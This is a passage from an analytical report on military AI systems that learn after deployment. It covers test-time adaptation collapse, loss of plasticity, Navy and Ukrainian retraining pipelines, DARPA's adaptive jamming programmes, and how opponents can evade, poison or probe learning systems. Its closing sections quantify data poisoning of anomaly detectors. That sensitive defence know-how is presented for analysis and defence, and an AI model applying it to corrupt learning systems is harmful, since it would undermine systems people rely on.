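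ETA learns only from confident answers that differ from its recent output, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the original weights. The penalty prevented collapse on the standard network, but not on every design. With a vision transformer, a different type of image network, EATA averaged 38.5% on the medium runs, compared with 42.0% for the unadapted model.

RDumb, the researchers' own method, runs ETA but resets the model to its original weights every 1,000 steps. It beat every earlier method on the standard network and did better than EATA on seven of nine network designs. With one of the nine, however, its accuracy on the hard runs was 8.0%, below the unadapted model's 9.3%. Resets work because adaptation is fast at first. ETA's accuracy peaked after about 12,500 images and then slowly declined. At 30 frames a second, a camera records 12,500 images in seven minutes, and the resets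 come every 36 minutes.

On the older and shorter benchmark, ETA scored 43.8% while the unadapted model scored 18.0%, so a tester relying on that benchmark would have approved a method that later collapsed. Even the longer test is equivalent to just under three days of video at 30 frames a second, which is shorter than a typical naval deployment. Press and colleagues looked for causes of the collapse and found that the weights kept growing as the model adapted. But the growth became pronounced only after accuracy had collapsed, so an alarm based on it would come too late.

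The benchmark consists of artificially corrupted photographs, not radar tracks, and most of the methods are several years old. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) found the same long-run problem with other kinds of shift and with newer methods. Those methods use a "teacher", a second copy of the model whose weights are a running average of the adapting copy's. The averaging did not prevent the decline, although it is meant to keep the teacher stable.

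The 2026 paper also criticizes resets because accuracy drops sharply after each one and no single interval suits every situation. Its alternative performed about as well without a reset interval to tune, although the method's own developers made the comparison. For a weapon, a drop in accuracy on a fixed schedule is a serious drawback, since an attack could come just after a reset. But a reset also restores exactly the version that testers examined, an advantage that accuracy scores do not measure.

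### Losing the ability to learn

A network that trains for long enough can also become worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. This lowers its performance on new cases, and the same system could also do worse on old ones because of forgetting.

Dohare and colleagues trained networks on a long series of two-class problems from ImageNet, such as telling cats from houses and then stop signs from school buses. Later problems were no harder than earlier ones, so a falling score meant the network was losing its ability to learn. The networks got up to 88% of test images right on early problems. By the 2,000th problem, they did little better than a simple linear model, and some did worse.

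A ship that updated its classifier every night would take five and a half years to reach 2,000 updates, but the decline can begin much earlier. In another experiment, the researchers trained a network on five classes of image, then added five more at a time until it had 100. At first it was more accurate than a network trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, eight stages in, and finished 5% less accurate. The researchers kept the old classes in the training data throughout, so forgetting does not explain the gap.

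Their most striking result came from a simulated four-legged robot learning to walk by trial and error. When they changed the friction of the floor every 2 million steps, a standard learning algorithm did well until the first change and then got steadily worse. When they kept the friction constant instead, the robot improved for about 3 million steps, but then its performance collapsed, and by 20 million steps it failed in every attempt. Since the surroundings hadn't changed, the learning process itself caused this failure.

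The causes are still under study. Many units in the failing networks had become inactive and no longer contributed to the answer. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) also cites research on weight growth. A step of 0.01 changes a weight of 1 by 1% but a weight of 10 by only 0.1%, so steps of the same size have less effect as the weights grow.

Keeping the weights small helped in Dohare and colleagues' experiments, but their own method, continual backpropagation, worked better. It resets a tiny proportion of rarely used units to random values at each step. Several popular training techniques, including dropout and the Adam optimizer, made the loss of learning ability worse. Random resets make the system harder to certify, because two ships with identical data could end up with different models unless engineers also controlled the random numbers.

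Later papers have questioned how general the problem is. Standard experiments switch abruptly from one task to the next. In *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?*, Liu and Mou (2026) blended neighbouring tasks to make the change gradual, and the networks kept their ability to learn for far longer. They argue that a small change in the task moves the best weights only slightly, so training can follow them, whereas after an abrupt change it can get stuck at a poor solution. They conclude that current benchmarks may exaggerate the problem.

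This is reassuring for seasonal changes such as a bird migration, but less so for war, where an opponent can introduce a new drone overnight and a ship can cross into a different sea within days. Liu and Mou suggest that engineers could create a gradual transition by mixing old and new data in changing proportions, but this requires stored old data and would slow the response to the new drone.

Wang, Chandra and Zhang (2025), in *Experience Replay Addresses Loss of Plasticity in Continual Learning*, report that loss of plasticity disappeared when they stored past data and processed it with a transformer, the type of network behind current language models. They tested this on regression, classification and the evaluation of action rules, and present the general claim as a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is correct, replay would address both forgetting and loss of plasticity, but the system would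 have to store and process old data on board.

### A frozen model with a growing memory

*Continual Field-Adaptive Models (CFAMs) for Post-Deployment Physical AI* (Singh, Pancholi et al., 2026) takes the separate-memory approach. Its robots keep learning in the field while every weight of the base model stays frozen. Six of its ten authors work for Skylark Labs, which developed the system, and the other four are at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of California, Berkeley. The paper presents the work as a step towards machines for defence and other dangerous jobs. The tasks are robotic skills such as grasping, walking on rough ground and flying an inspection route. Some missions are military, including a sweep for explosive devices, but none involves choosing or attacking a target, and the paper states that its results "do not imply autonomous weapon selection or engagement".

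Before deployment, an operator demonstrates each task, and the software divides the demonstration into phases such as approaching, grasping and lifting. It stores each phase in the memory as an entry containing a binary code for the situation, the recorded movement and the positions of key points on the object. In use, the robot finds the entry whose code differs in the fewest digits from the code for the current situation. It then shifts and rotates the stored movement to fit the object's new position. If a box has moved 20 centimetres to the left, for example, the arm's path moves with it.

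The robot adds a new entry by itself only when the base model's confidence is low, the situation is near the edge of what an existing entry covers, and onboard sensors, which check things such as contact, force and stability, show that the movement succeeded. Adding an entry needs no gradient step and no label from an operator. The software keeps entries that the robot reuses, lets unused ones fade until it deletes them, and merges near-duplicates to keep the memory within a fixed size.

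The authors report three measures of success before and after this growth:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Single skills | 74.0% | 87.9% |
| Whole tasks on five physical robots | 65.8% | 68.0% |
| Ten longer missions | 70.3% | 80.5% |

The main result is a gain of 13.9 points on single skills, but the gain on whole tasks was only between 1.8 and 2.4 points on each robot. Singh and colleagues warn that the two measures use different units and that readers should not derive one from the other. Still, each task consists of two to four skills, so it is puzzling that a large improvement on skills led to only a small improvement on tasks. The paper gives no confidence intervals, so a gain of two points is hard to interpret.

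It is also unclear what the 87.9% measures. According to one passage, the grown memory was scored on held-out tests, which it had not learned from. Elsewhere, the paper attributes the same score to the stream of variations that the robots did learn from, and reports that the physical robots were not retested on the held-out set. If the scores come from the learning stream, part of the gain may come from handling situations that the robot had already stored.

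The evidence on forgetting comes only from simulation. A robot encountered five environments in turn, and the researchers retested it on the earlier ones after each stage. Averaged over the stages, backward transfer (the change in performance on earlier environments) was −0.5 points for the new system and −11.4 for a LoRA adapter. After the fifth environment, the values were −0.6 and −18.2, so the adapter's forgetting was getting worse. Performance fell by more than five points on about 35% of earlier tasks with the adapter, compared with 2% with the new system.

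In the first environment the adapter gained 16.8 points and the memory system 14.2, but by the fifth the adapter's gain had dropped to 7.8 while the memory system still gained 12.4. Including an adapter with replay or with penalties for changing important weights would make the comparison more informative. Singh and colleagues mention these remedies but do not test them, arguing that they need training data and gradient computation that a field device lacks. Their results are good evidence that a plain adapter forgets, but not that a separate memory works better than the standard remedies.

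The low forgetting is plausible because adding an entry does not change the base model or the older entries. But the bird prototypes showed that behaviour can change even when what was already stored does not. The paper's no-interference result covers only entries whose ranges do not overlap, and merging entries can lose detail.

A bigger difficulty in applying the method to the ship's classifier is that a radar cannot confirm that a track was a bird. The robot can check by touch whether it is holding a shield, and this check replaces the missing label. The low-confidence condition would also fail, because the ship's classifier labels the new drone as a bird with high confidence, so the system would not store anything. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that a confidently wrong base model can suppress the safeguard, that a wrong entry can persist and be reused, and that they have not measured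 how often false entries occur. They also exclude open-world novelty, meaning situations for which the robot has no related skill. The method might help a system follow a familiar type of drone through new weather, but an object like the balloon would be outside its scope.

### Learning by trial on the live environment

Learning in service may be the only way a system can learn to handle situations that nobody anticipated. *Resilient Radio Access Networks* (Matthiesen, Dekorsy and Popovski, 2025) makes this argument for mobile phone networks, which must keep working through disasters. Training minimizes average loss, which a rare event hardly affects. Suppose an ordinary error has a loss of 1 and happens in 5% of cases, while a rare event has a loss of 1,000 and a one-in-a-million chance of happening. Ordinary errors then add 0.05 to the expected loss and the rare event adds 0.001, a fiftieth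 as much, so training does little to prepare the model for it. Engineers can add examples of rare events to the training data, but only of events they have thought of.

Matthiesen and colleagues conclude that, among statistical methods, only continued learning in service can cope with drastic change. Their argument is theoretical, and they concede that large language models sometimes handle unfamiliar cases better than the theory predicts. They also warn that continued learning is dangerous, because the system has to find out what works after a drastic change by "actively experimenting with the environment". Some experiments will fail, and the failures may be expensive, irreversible or deadly. For example, a phone network might test an unreliable mode just when rescuers need to make a call.

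Suppose a ship has a countermeasure that defeats 90% of incoming missiles, and several untested alternatives that would defeat 50% on average. If it tries an alternative in one engagement out of ten, its success rate falls from 90% to 86%, so four more missiles in every hundred get through. If it never tries one, it will not discover any alternative that might work 95% of the time, or find a replacement when an opponent learns to defeat the usual method.

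The problem is worse when the decision is whether to fire. The ship gets little information about tracks it leaves alone, so a system that learned this decision by trial would sometimes have to engage a track it had classified as harmless, or hold fire on one it had classified as a threat. Such exploratory actions are routine in civilian reinforcement learning, but in combat, collecting data this way could mean shooting at an airliner or letting a missile through.

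Faster computers would not remove the need for experiments. As Matthiesen and colleagues point out, the time needed to adapt depends on how many informative actions the system takes as well as how quickly it calculates. They suggest learning causes instead of correlations, because knowledge of a cause is more likely to remain valid when the surroundings change and would reduce the number of experiments. For example, any drone that flies with propellers will produce a propeller signature, whatever its speed. But they describe methods for discovering such causes as still at an early stage.

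Developers can also move the experiments into a simulator. In *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) trained a simulated drone to avoid other aircraft while its sensor readings became less reliable in stages. They use "catastrophic forgetting" in an unusual sense, to mean a drift in the drone's estimates of how well its actions will turn out. Their method keeps the errors in these estimates statistically similar from one stage to the next.

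They then gave the drone a kind of false satellite-navigation signal that had not been used in its training. When the signals had a fixed error, the drone completed 99–100% of its missions, compared with 20–24% for the best existing method designed to resist interference. An ordinary method without such protection did better than the existing protected methods, though still much worse than the new method, so the protected methods were a weak standard for comparison. All the tests were done in simulation. Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance can fall, but it applies only if a new attack disturbs the estimates in roughly the same way as the final stage of training.

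A ship could still run some harmless experiments, such as pointing a camera at one slow track in fifty, chosen at random, including tracks that the classifier confidently labels as birds. A wrong guess would waste a few seconds of camera time, and the random choice would avoid the bias that comes from checking only the targets the ship engages. This would work for learning what a track is, but not for learning whether an untried countermeasure can stop a missile.

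## Learning between missions and during a mission: what has been built

The updating methods in the previous section can run in a data centre ashore between missions, or inside the weapon during one. The US Navy and Ukraine have set up ways to learn from combat or field data between missions. Two American electronic warfare programmes tried to put the learning on board, but their sponsors published more about the programmes' aims than about their results.

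### The steps in each route

Suppose the crew of the ship in the running example has noticed the new drones and asks for a classifier that recognizes them. The times in this table are invented:

| Step | What happens | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Record | The ship saves radar tracks and camera images | 5 days |
| Transfer | The crew sends them ashore | 1 day |
| Label | Analysts decide what each track was | 3 days |
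| Retrain | Engineers train a new version on old and new data | 0.5 days |
| Test | Testers run the new version on stored cases | 3 days |
| Approve | An official accepts it for service | 2 days |
| Distribute | The crew downloads and installs it | 0.5 days |
| Total | | 15 days |

The ship detects ten tracks an hour, and 6% of them are new drones, so about 216 new drones pass before the new version arrives. Training the model ten times faster would shorten the cycle by less than half a day, while halving the time for labelling and testing would shorten it by three days.

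A system that learns on board senses a signal or object, updates its own model, acts, and uses its assessment of the result in the next update. A cycle can take seconds or minutes. Much of the time is saved because no analyst labels the data, no tester examines the new version and no official approves it. Testing and approval take five of the fifteen days in the table, so better networks and faster computers alone could not make the shore route as fast. With on-board learning, testers have to check the system's update rule before it is used.

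### Mine-hunting drones

The US Navy updates its mine-finding software on shore. Underwater drones scan the seabed with sonar, a recognition model picks out suspicious shapes, and sailors review the images, as Bloomberg reported in 2024. The Navy and the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, started Project AMMO in 2022 to keep these models up to date. The models need retraining because the same mine looks different on sand, on rock and among debris. In coastal waters, marine life also clutters the images and makes recognition worse, according to Navy SBIR's *Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) in Complex Underwater Environments*, a call for research proposals.

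According to Edwards in *DIU, Navy Issue Success Memos to 5 Machine Learning Operations Toolset Providers*, contractors such as Northrop Grumman, SeeByte and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory build the recognition models, and five software companies supply the tools for modifying, tracking and redeploying them. At a naval exercise in autumn 2023, the team collected sensor data, trained new models on a wider range of threats and returned the models to the operators.

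The main result of that exercise was a 97% cut in the time needed to update the models. Defense Daily's *Navy, DIU Tout Fast-Paced Retraining Of Automatic Target Recognition For UUVs* describes this as a fall from six months to a few days. *U.S. Navy makes mine detection intelligence more trustworthy with Domino*, from the main vendor, Domino Data Lab, lists a fall from six months to six days for deployment and from twelve months to six days for retraining. Six days is about 3% of six months, so the 97% figure probably refers to deployment.

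These numbers come from the Navy, the office that sponsored the project and a company that sells the software, so although they agree, they are not independent measurements. They are also little evidence about learning algorithms. According to Domino Data Lab's *Mean time to effect* (2026), recognition updates used to wait for hardware maintenance until the team separated the two schedules. Bloomberg reported that the Navy can now send a model to a drone when it surfaces, without taking it out of the water. Both changes would save just as much time if engineers had written the new software by hand.

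DIU officials also told Bloomberg that the technology had halved the time needed to search the seabed, and that missions were two days shorter and used ten fewer sailors. Most of this gain probably comes from having a recognition model at all, because sailors no longer have to look through all the footage. A frozen model would provide most of the gain too, as long as the seabed stayed familiar. Neither Bloomberg nor Domino reports the share of mines found or the number of false alarms before and after retraining. Time savings don't show whether retraining improved detection, because a model that flagged half as many objects would save sailors time even if it missed more mines.

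The programme has still grown quickly. It received $16.5 million in 2025, when its scope was already expanding beyond mines, according to Axios' *Domino snags $16.5 million AI deal amid Pentagon software push* (2025). In April 2026, while American forces were clearing Iranian mines from the Strait of Hormuz, the Navy awarded Domino a further contract worth up to $99.7 million. The company's chief operating officer, Thomas Robinson, said in *US Navy turns to AI firm Domino* (Stone, 2026) that drones trained on Russian mines in the Baltic could be ready for Iranian mines in "a week rather than a year".

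The contractor gave this as a hypothetical example, and a Navy spokesman could not immediately comment. A week is realistic only if the Navy already has labelled sonar images of Iranian mines or can collect them within days. If it first has to find mines, recover them and scan them on different kinds of seabed, recording and labelling could take far longer than training.

### Red Sea engagements

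American warships in the Red Sea gave the Navy much more combat data. Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025) reports that the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, attacked them 170 times in 15 months, and that American forces shot down 480 Houthi drones. The Navy's earlier test data had come from a different distribution, because the Navy had learned how surroundings affect its combat systems mainly from simulations and from live firing off Virginia and Southern California. A U.S. Naval Institute assessment describes those waters as less challenging than the Red Sea coast and puts the effect of the new surroundings first among its lessons.

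Ships send their recordings to the Naval Surface and Mine Warfighting Development Center in California. The destroyer USS Mason alone sent about five terabytes, according to USNI News' *Red Sea Combat Experience Helping Refine Surface Warfare Education, Say Navy Leaders* (2024). Sending that much in 48 hours would take a continuous link of about 230 megabits per second, so data transfer is a constraint for a ship at sea. Janes reports that tactics instructors ashore study the data with analysts from the Navy's independent assessment agent. They then advise crews on matters such as radar tuning, according to C4ISRNET (2024).

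The Navy has given two versions of how much faster this became:

| Source of the figure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Captain Joseph Baggett, August 2024 | 55 days | 72 hours |
| Vice Admiral Brendan McLane, January 2025 | about 40 days | 48 hours, plus a few for final checks |

The Australian Naval Institute reported Baggett's figures, and the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reported McLane's. The two officers may have counted slightly different steps, but both describe a cut of about 95%. The fleet used the loop 55 times in 15 months, about once every eight days, according to Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025).

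The most striking case is the destroyer USS Stockdale, which came under Houthi attack in November 2024 as it left the Red Sea. In the six to nine hours before it entered the danger area, its crew used analysis from San Diego at least three times to adjust the radar and tactics. Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, who described this to Defense One, called the support a "game changer". That is a satisfied user's view, and without a comparison we can't tell how the ship would have done with its old settings. *Navy Leaders Say Faster Training Is Key Lesson Learned* (2025) reports that the Navy has said little publicly about what its ships fired or faced in the Red Sea, so outsiders have little to check the claim against.

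Engineers also changed the software of Aegis, the combat management system on American destroyers. In a sponsored post, its developer Lockheed Martin describes sending small updates to ships in the Red Sea, where the crews installed them. The company says its team and the Navy's went from a stated need to a certified update within days, and that critical software needs rigorous testing before use. If the account is accurate, the Navy kept the approval step and gained speed by making each change small, which left less to test.

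People studied the recordings and changed settings, tactics and ordinary code, none of which requires machine learning. A learning classifier would also need someone to watch the radar playback and label each signal, for example as an airliner, a seagull or a military aircraft, as Alex Campbell of DIU explained in Seapower's *DIU Is Vehicle for Boosting Navy Technology*. Campbell also saw much room for improvement in how destroyers save the terabytes of data they generate each day and get them to engineers. The Red Sea loop has sped up recording and transfer, which would also help a future classifier, but labelling would still take many hours of human work.

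### Drone guidance trained on Ukrainian data

Ukraine has organized its battlefield recordings for machine learning. More than 100 Ukrainian companies train models in a secure environment called Brave1 Dataroom, according to the Ukrainian Ministry of Defence's *Over 100 Ukrainian companies are already leveraging Brave1 Dataroom*. The data include ordinary and thermal images of aerial targets in different weather, and one of their main uses is to develop software that interceptor drones use to detect and pursue enemy drones. Training on images from different weather addresses the kind of shift that made Maven much worse at recognizing tanks in snow.

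In March 2026, Ukraine also opened battlefield data to allied countries, according to Reuters' *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models* (2026). RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine allows partners to train AI on real battlefield data* (2026) reported that the collection contains millions of frames from tens of thousands of flights. The frames are already annotated, according to Euromaidan Press' *9,000 drones, terabytes a day*, so developers can skip much of the annotation work, the slowest step in the pipeline.

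Developers submit their training and validation code to the platform, which runs it without giving them the footage, a Ukrainian defence official told UNITED24 Media. This protects the data but may make it harder for developers to notice a mislabelled batch of frames. If the validation frames come from the same flights as the training frames, a good score is weak evidence that the model will perform well on next month's drones. A more demanding test would be to train the model on flights up to a certain date and score it only on later ones.

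These accounts show that Ukraine has a large supply of training data and many companies using it. They are not evidence that retraining has raised the share of drones that hit their targets. Even if guided drones hit more often than manually flown ones, the guidance itself could explain the difference, since a model that is never retrained can also steer a drone after jamming has cut its radio link. Measuring the benefit of retraining would require flying the old and new versions of a model against the same kind of target in the same weeks.

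How quickly war requires software to be updated is also less certain than it may seem. Sofia, Mendez and colleagues (2026) argue in *Software-Defined Defence*, a white paper from the Munich research institute fortiss, that European militaries buy platforms over decades but must update the software on them within days or hours. Citing experience from Ukraine, they say quick software changes can influence outcomes within months instead of years. Their proposals draw on methods from civilian industries such as car making, and they say many of these still need validation under contested conditions. They expect trials of the full update loop under realistic conditions only in 2029–2030.

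### Jammers that learn in flight

Retraining ashore is too slow against a radar that can change its waveform with every transmission (see the first section). DARPA began work on cognitive electronic warfare in 2010 and started two main programmes, according to Defence Industries' *Pentagon Looks To Adaptive EW Systems To Thwart Future Adversaries*. Behavioral Learning for Adaptive Electronic Warfare (BLADE) targeted radio communications, and Adaptive Radar Countermeasures (ARC) targeted radars.

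John Thompson, a director at Northrop Grumman, distinguished agile, adaptive and cognitive systems in Aviation Today's *Cognitive Electronic Warfare: Radio Frequency Spectrum Meets Machine Learning*. An agile system switches frequencies in a set sequence. An adaptive system responds to changes it senses, but within the limits of its program. A cognitive system goes beyond its original programming when it meets an unknown signal. This report uses "adaptive" more broadly than Thompson does.

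DARPA described ARC's loop in four steps. The software isolates an unknown radar signal from the other signals around it, works out what threat the radar poses, creates and transmits a countermeasure, and assesses the effect from the radar's observable behaviour. BLADE had a similar loop for radios. The assessment step makes learning on board possible because the observed reaction replaces an analyst's label.

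The reaction is an uncertain label, however. Suppose a radio link goes quiet after 80% of effective jamming attempts, but also after 30% of ineffective ones, because people pause anyway. If the software starts with a 50% probability that a technique works, it can update that probability after one silence:

0.5 × 0.8 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.3) = 73%

After three silences in a row, the probability is 95% if the silences are independent. If the operators had finished their conversation, all three silences would have the same cause and 95% would be far too high. The same problem arises with radars, because a radar that stops following an aircraft may have lost it or handed it over to another radar.

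Survival is an even poorer label for whether a countermeasure worked. Defence Industries describes a system that checks whether its aircraft is still working properly after using a countermeasure and, if so, applies what it has learned in later encounters. As with the decoy in the previous section, the aircraft may have survived for other reasons. The surviving systems also hold mostly records of apparent success, because when a countermeasure fails badly, the aircraft may be lost together with its memory.

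*Lockheed Martin Demonstrates Adaptive Communications Jamming* (RF Globalnet, June 2016) gives the developer's account of the best-documented test, a series of BLADE flights at a government test site. Engineers from Lockheed Martin and its subcontractor Raytheon flew for several hours in a modified Piper Navajo, a small twin-engined aircraft. BLADE's software ran on a Raytheon electronic-warfare system and collected test signals from military radios, mobile phones and specialized data links. More than 25 people from several government organizations watched as the system sensed, characterized and jammed radios that adapted to it.

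The developer claimed that BLADE could do this "in minutes, not months". The comparison is with the older method, in which specialists develop a countermeasure by hand in a laboratory. As in the shore pipeline, part of the time saved may come from omitting human checks. The release gives no success rate, number of trials or false alarm rate, and no comparison with a fixed jammer on the same signals. The presence of outside observers makes it more credible that the flights worked in some sense, but the release includes no assessment by them.

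It is also unclear how much the system learned in flight. A jammer could try several prepared techniques, keep the one that works and discard it after landing, or it could permanently change its model. Both would look like adaptation to an observer on the ground, but the second is much harder to test. The release says that the software creates new countermeasures, so it probably did more than pick from a list, but the release doesn't say what the system retained between flights.

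Because the test signals were instrumented, the engineers could probably have measured what actually happened to each radio and compared it with what the software inferred. That comparison would show how reliable the assessment step is, and a combat flight could never provide it, but the release does not report one. DARPA's *BLADE* page now marks the programme as complete and gives its aims but no results.

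Two teams worked on ARC. Leidos wrote algorithms that its subcontractor Exelis was to run on real electronic-warfare hardware in a test environment, according to ASDNews' *Exelis, Leidos Continue Work to Counter Future Radar Threats* (2015). BAE Systems, the other developer, reported in *DARPA extends cognitive electronic warfare development contract* (2016) that it had characterized and countered advanced threats in a closed-loop test environment, where the simulated radar reacts to the jamming. DARPA's funding for BAE's work reached $35.5 million. The next phase was to test the system against the most advanced radars in the American inventory, though an opponent's radar may react in ways that nobody has modelled.

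More data would help, but Chris Rappa of BAE Systems told Aviation Today that no large collection of data on unknown radars exists and that the available signals are often weak, unlabelled and out of date. Developers therefore rely on simulation. The shortage of data is a reason to have systems learn in flight, where they receive real signals, but it also makes it hard for developers to show beforehand that such learning will work.

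Paul Tilghman, the DARPA manager of both programmes, nevertheless argued in AFCEA's *Smarter AI for Electronic Warfare* that electronic warfare is a good place to let AI act by itself, because the system does not control a lethal weapon and can correct a bad decision almost at once. This is largely right for communications jamming, where a failed attempt wastes a few seconds. The argument is less convincing for an aircraft that needs its jammer to stop a missile. Mistakes can also affect bystanders. Thompson gave the example of an air traffic control radar that serves both hostile military aircraft and commercial ones.

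Tilghman could not discuss schedules or test methods because the subject was sensitive, but he predicted that the technology would be available in five to ten years. Around the same time, Thompson told Aviation Today that the vast majority of fielded systems for detecting enemy radars still used lookup tables. Northrop Grumman was then developing machine-learning algorithms for the EA-18G Growler, the US Navy's jamming aircraft. The algorithms were due to enter the fleet around 2025.

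A planned date does not show that the Growler received the algorithms. Even if it did, the algorithms could be frozen models that engineers train ashore and that classify unfamiliar signals without learning in flight. DARPA and its contractors made their statements during development, so those statements cannot establish that any jammer in service in 2026 changes its own model during a mission.

### How the two routes compare

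| Case | What changes | Where | Reported speed | Who checks the result | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project AMMO | Mine-recognition model | Ashore | 6 days | Sailors review images | Vendor, Navy and DIU |
| Red Sea loop | Radar settings, tactics, software | Ashore | 48–72 hours for analysis | Navy analysts | Navy officers, as users |
| Ukrainian data platform | Drone-guidance models | Secure platform | Effects within months | Developers' validation code | Sofia and colleagues, for Ukraine generally |
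| BLADE | Radio countermeasures | On board | Minutes | The system's own assessment | Developer |
| ARC | Radar countermeasures | On board | Real time, as a goal | The system's own assessment | DARPA |

Whether on-board learning is worth its risks depends on how fast the opponent changes. Suppose an opponent introduces something new every T days and an update takes C days. If C is smaller than T, the share of time during which the system is up to date is

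1 − C/T

and otherwise it is zero. If a new type of mine appears every 180 days, a six-month cycle never catches up, while a six-day cycle keeps the model current about 97% of the time. Learning on board could add at most three percentage points. If a new drone appears every 30 days, the share is 50% with the fifteen-day cycle from the invented timetable and 80% with a six-day one. Against a radar that changes within seconds, no shore cycle is of any use.

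The formula assumes that people notice each change at once and that every update works, but it suggests that most of the benefit for mines and drones comes from shortening the slow update cycle on shore. The Navy's documented gains came from doing this, through better tools and distribution in AMMO and faster transfer and analysis in the Red Sea loop. Electronic warfare has the strongest case for learning on board, although the published evidence for it there is the weakest.

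A direct test would score four versions on the same later engagements: the old system, the old system with manually adjusted settings, a retrained model, and a model that learns during use. Testers could use recordings to do this for a mine or drone classifier. Testing a jammer would require a simulator or live radars that respond, because a recording shows only how the radar reacted to the original jamming, not how it would react to the new version's.

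None of these public accounts describes a weapon that changes its own target recognition during a mission. AMMO's drones receive finished models, and Ukrainian developers train theirs on a separate platform. Militaries keep such details secret, so such a weapon may exist without public documentation. The closest description comes from Rappa, who told Aviation Today that a cognitive system could change the features it uses to classify a signal, based on what it is learning. Rappa was describing what electronic-warfare systems might do, not a missile or an armed drone in service.

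## How an opponent can shape what the system learns

A jammer that learns in flight learns from the radar it is trying to defeat, and the ship's classifier learns about drones partly from those an opponent sends. An opponent who knows this can choose what to send or keep hidden to influence what the system learns.

### Evasion, poisoning, probing and withholding

Evasion exploits a weakness that a model already has, as when an opponent flies a drone at a gull's speed. In poisoning, the opponent creates a new weakness by sending some drones mainly to influence the model's next update, then benefits when other drones arrive later. In probing, the opponent presents the system with something harmless and watches how it responds. Withholding means hiding a signal or tactic until war, so that nobody can record it and train a model on it.

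| Method | Frozen model | Learning between missions | Learning during a mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Works for as long as the model is in service | Works until an update fixes the weakness | May stop working within hours |
| Poisoning | Possible only through the original training data | Possible if planted recordings get past analysts | Possible with no analyst in between |
| Probing | Findings stay valid | Findings may expire with each version | Findings expire quickly, but each probe can also alter the model |
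| Withholding | Works until engineers replace the model | Works until the first recordings reach shore | Works at least until first contact |

Only poisoning depends on learning, so freezing the model when it enters service prevents poisoning from then on. But learning can weaken the other three methods, so freezing the model can leave the system more exposed to them.

Militaries routinely withhold some of their electronic warfare settings and procedures because an opponent who knew them in advance could neutralize them. Fountain and Humbert (2021), in *Improving the Capabilities of Cognitive Radar & EW Systems*, describe these as wartime reserve modes. A library of known signals has no entry for such a mode, and they consider it extremely unlikely that anyone will record many of them before a real conflict. Both work for Rohde & Schwarz, which sells equipment for recording and simulating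 signals, but their point follows from the definition of a reserve mode. This is a strong argument for systems that learn in service, since the first real examples will arrive during battle. However, that is also when the opponent has the most influence over the data.

*Identifying Cognitive Radars* (2019) describes how probing could work against a radar that adjusts its waveform and beam to each target. A drone varies its movements and records how the radar responds. The analysis comes from economics. If a shopper's purchases at different prices are consistent with one another, an economist can construct a utility function, a numerical ranking of the options, that explains them and helps predict the next purchase. The drone's movements take the place of prices, and the radar's settings take the place of purchases. The radar does not have to learn for this to work, because its responses can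 also reveal a fixed rule for choosing settings.

*How can a Cognitive Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2021) proposes that a radar can hide its priorities by choosing responses that mislead an opponent who is probing it. The radar loses some tracking performance because these are not the responses it would otherwise choose. A later paper, *How can a Radar Mask its Cognition?* (2022), leaves open what happens when the opponent knows about the masking.

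### What it costs to resist planted data

Suppose the ship's system keeps a running average, m, of the speed of hostile drones. With a = 0.01, as before, each new drone has a weight of 1%. The drones in this invented example are faster than the earlier ones and fly at 50 metres per second. The opponent then plants some slow drones, so that 10% of observations are at 20 metres per second. The average settles at

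0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 20 = 47

If the system's expected range for drones is within 10 metres per second of the average, an attacking drone at 58 now falls outside it. A lower value of a would delay this but not prevent it, because the average would still reach 47.

Limiting how hard each observation can pull on the average works better. If the system treats any difference larger than 10 metres per second as exactly 10, the average settles where the two pulls balance:

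0.9 × (50 − m) = 0.1 × 10

This gives about 48.9, and the drone at 58 is back within range. But suppose the opponent's drones really do slow to 20 metres per second. Without a limit, each observation closes 1% of the remaining gap, so the average covers half the change after 69 observations. With the limit, the average can move only 0.1 metres per second per observation, so covering the full 15 metres per second takes 150 observations.

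| Limit on each observation's pull | Average with 10% planted | Observations needed to cover half of a real change |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0 | 69 |
| 20 m/s | 47.8 | 79 |
| 10 m/s | 48.9 | 150 |
| 5 m/s | 49.4 | 300 |

Making the system harder to deceive therefore slows its adaptation, and the delay rises steeply as the limit tightens. Lowering the limit from 10 to 5 reduces the error by about half a metre per second but doubles the delay.

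Discarding distant observations altogether would be worse. A system that ignored any speed more than 10 metres per second from its average would be unaffected by drones flying at 20. But the opponent could send drones at speeds just inside the cutoff and still pull the average down to about 48.9, and the system would never adapt to a real overnight drop to 20.

No rule based on speed alone can avoid this trade-off. If 10% of the drones are slower, the system receives the same data whether the opponent has introduced a slower model or planted slow drones to mislead it. It should adapt only to the new model, but it can't distinguish the two cases by speed.

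Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, worked out how much data an attacker needs. They studied a program that stores the average of normal data and flags anything further from it than a set distance, the radius. The attacker can add data but can't alter what is already there. Suppose the program starts with n examples and the attacker wants to move the average by D radii. If every new example comes from the attacker, the number needed is

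n × (e^D − 1) if the program averages everything it has ever seen

n × D if old examples make way for new ones, so that n stays fixed

With n = 100 and D = 5, the attacker needs about 14,700 examples in the first case and 500 in the second. Unlimited memory is safer because each new example counts for less than the one before, but this also makes the program ever slower to follow a real change. The ship's running average behaves like the second program, with n = 1/a = 100.

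The attacker can move the average much less when planting only a share v of the new data. The expected shift never exceeds v/(1 − v) radii, however long the attack lasts. With 10% planted and a radius of 10 metres per second, the maximum expected shift is 1.11 metres per second, the same error as in the example with the limit. Moving the average by three radii would require planting 75% of the data.

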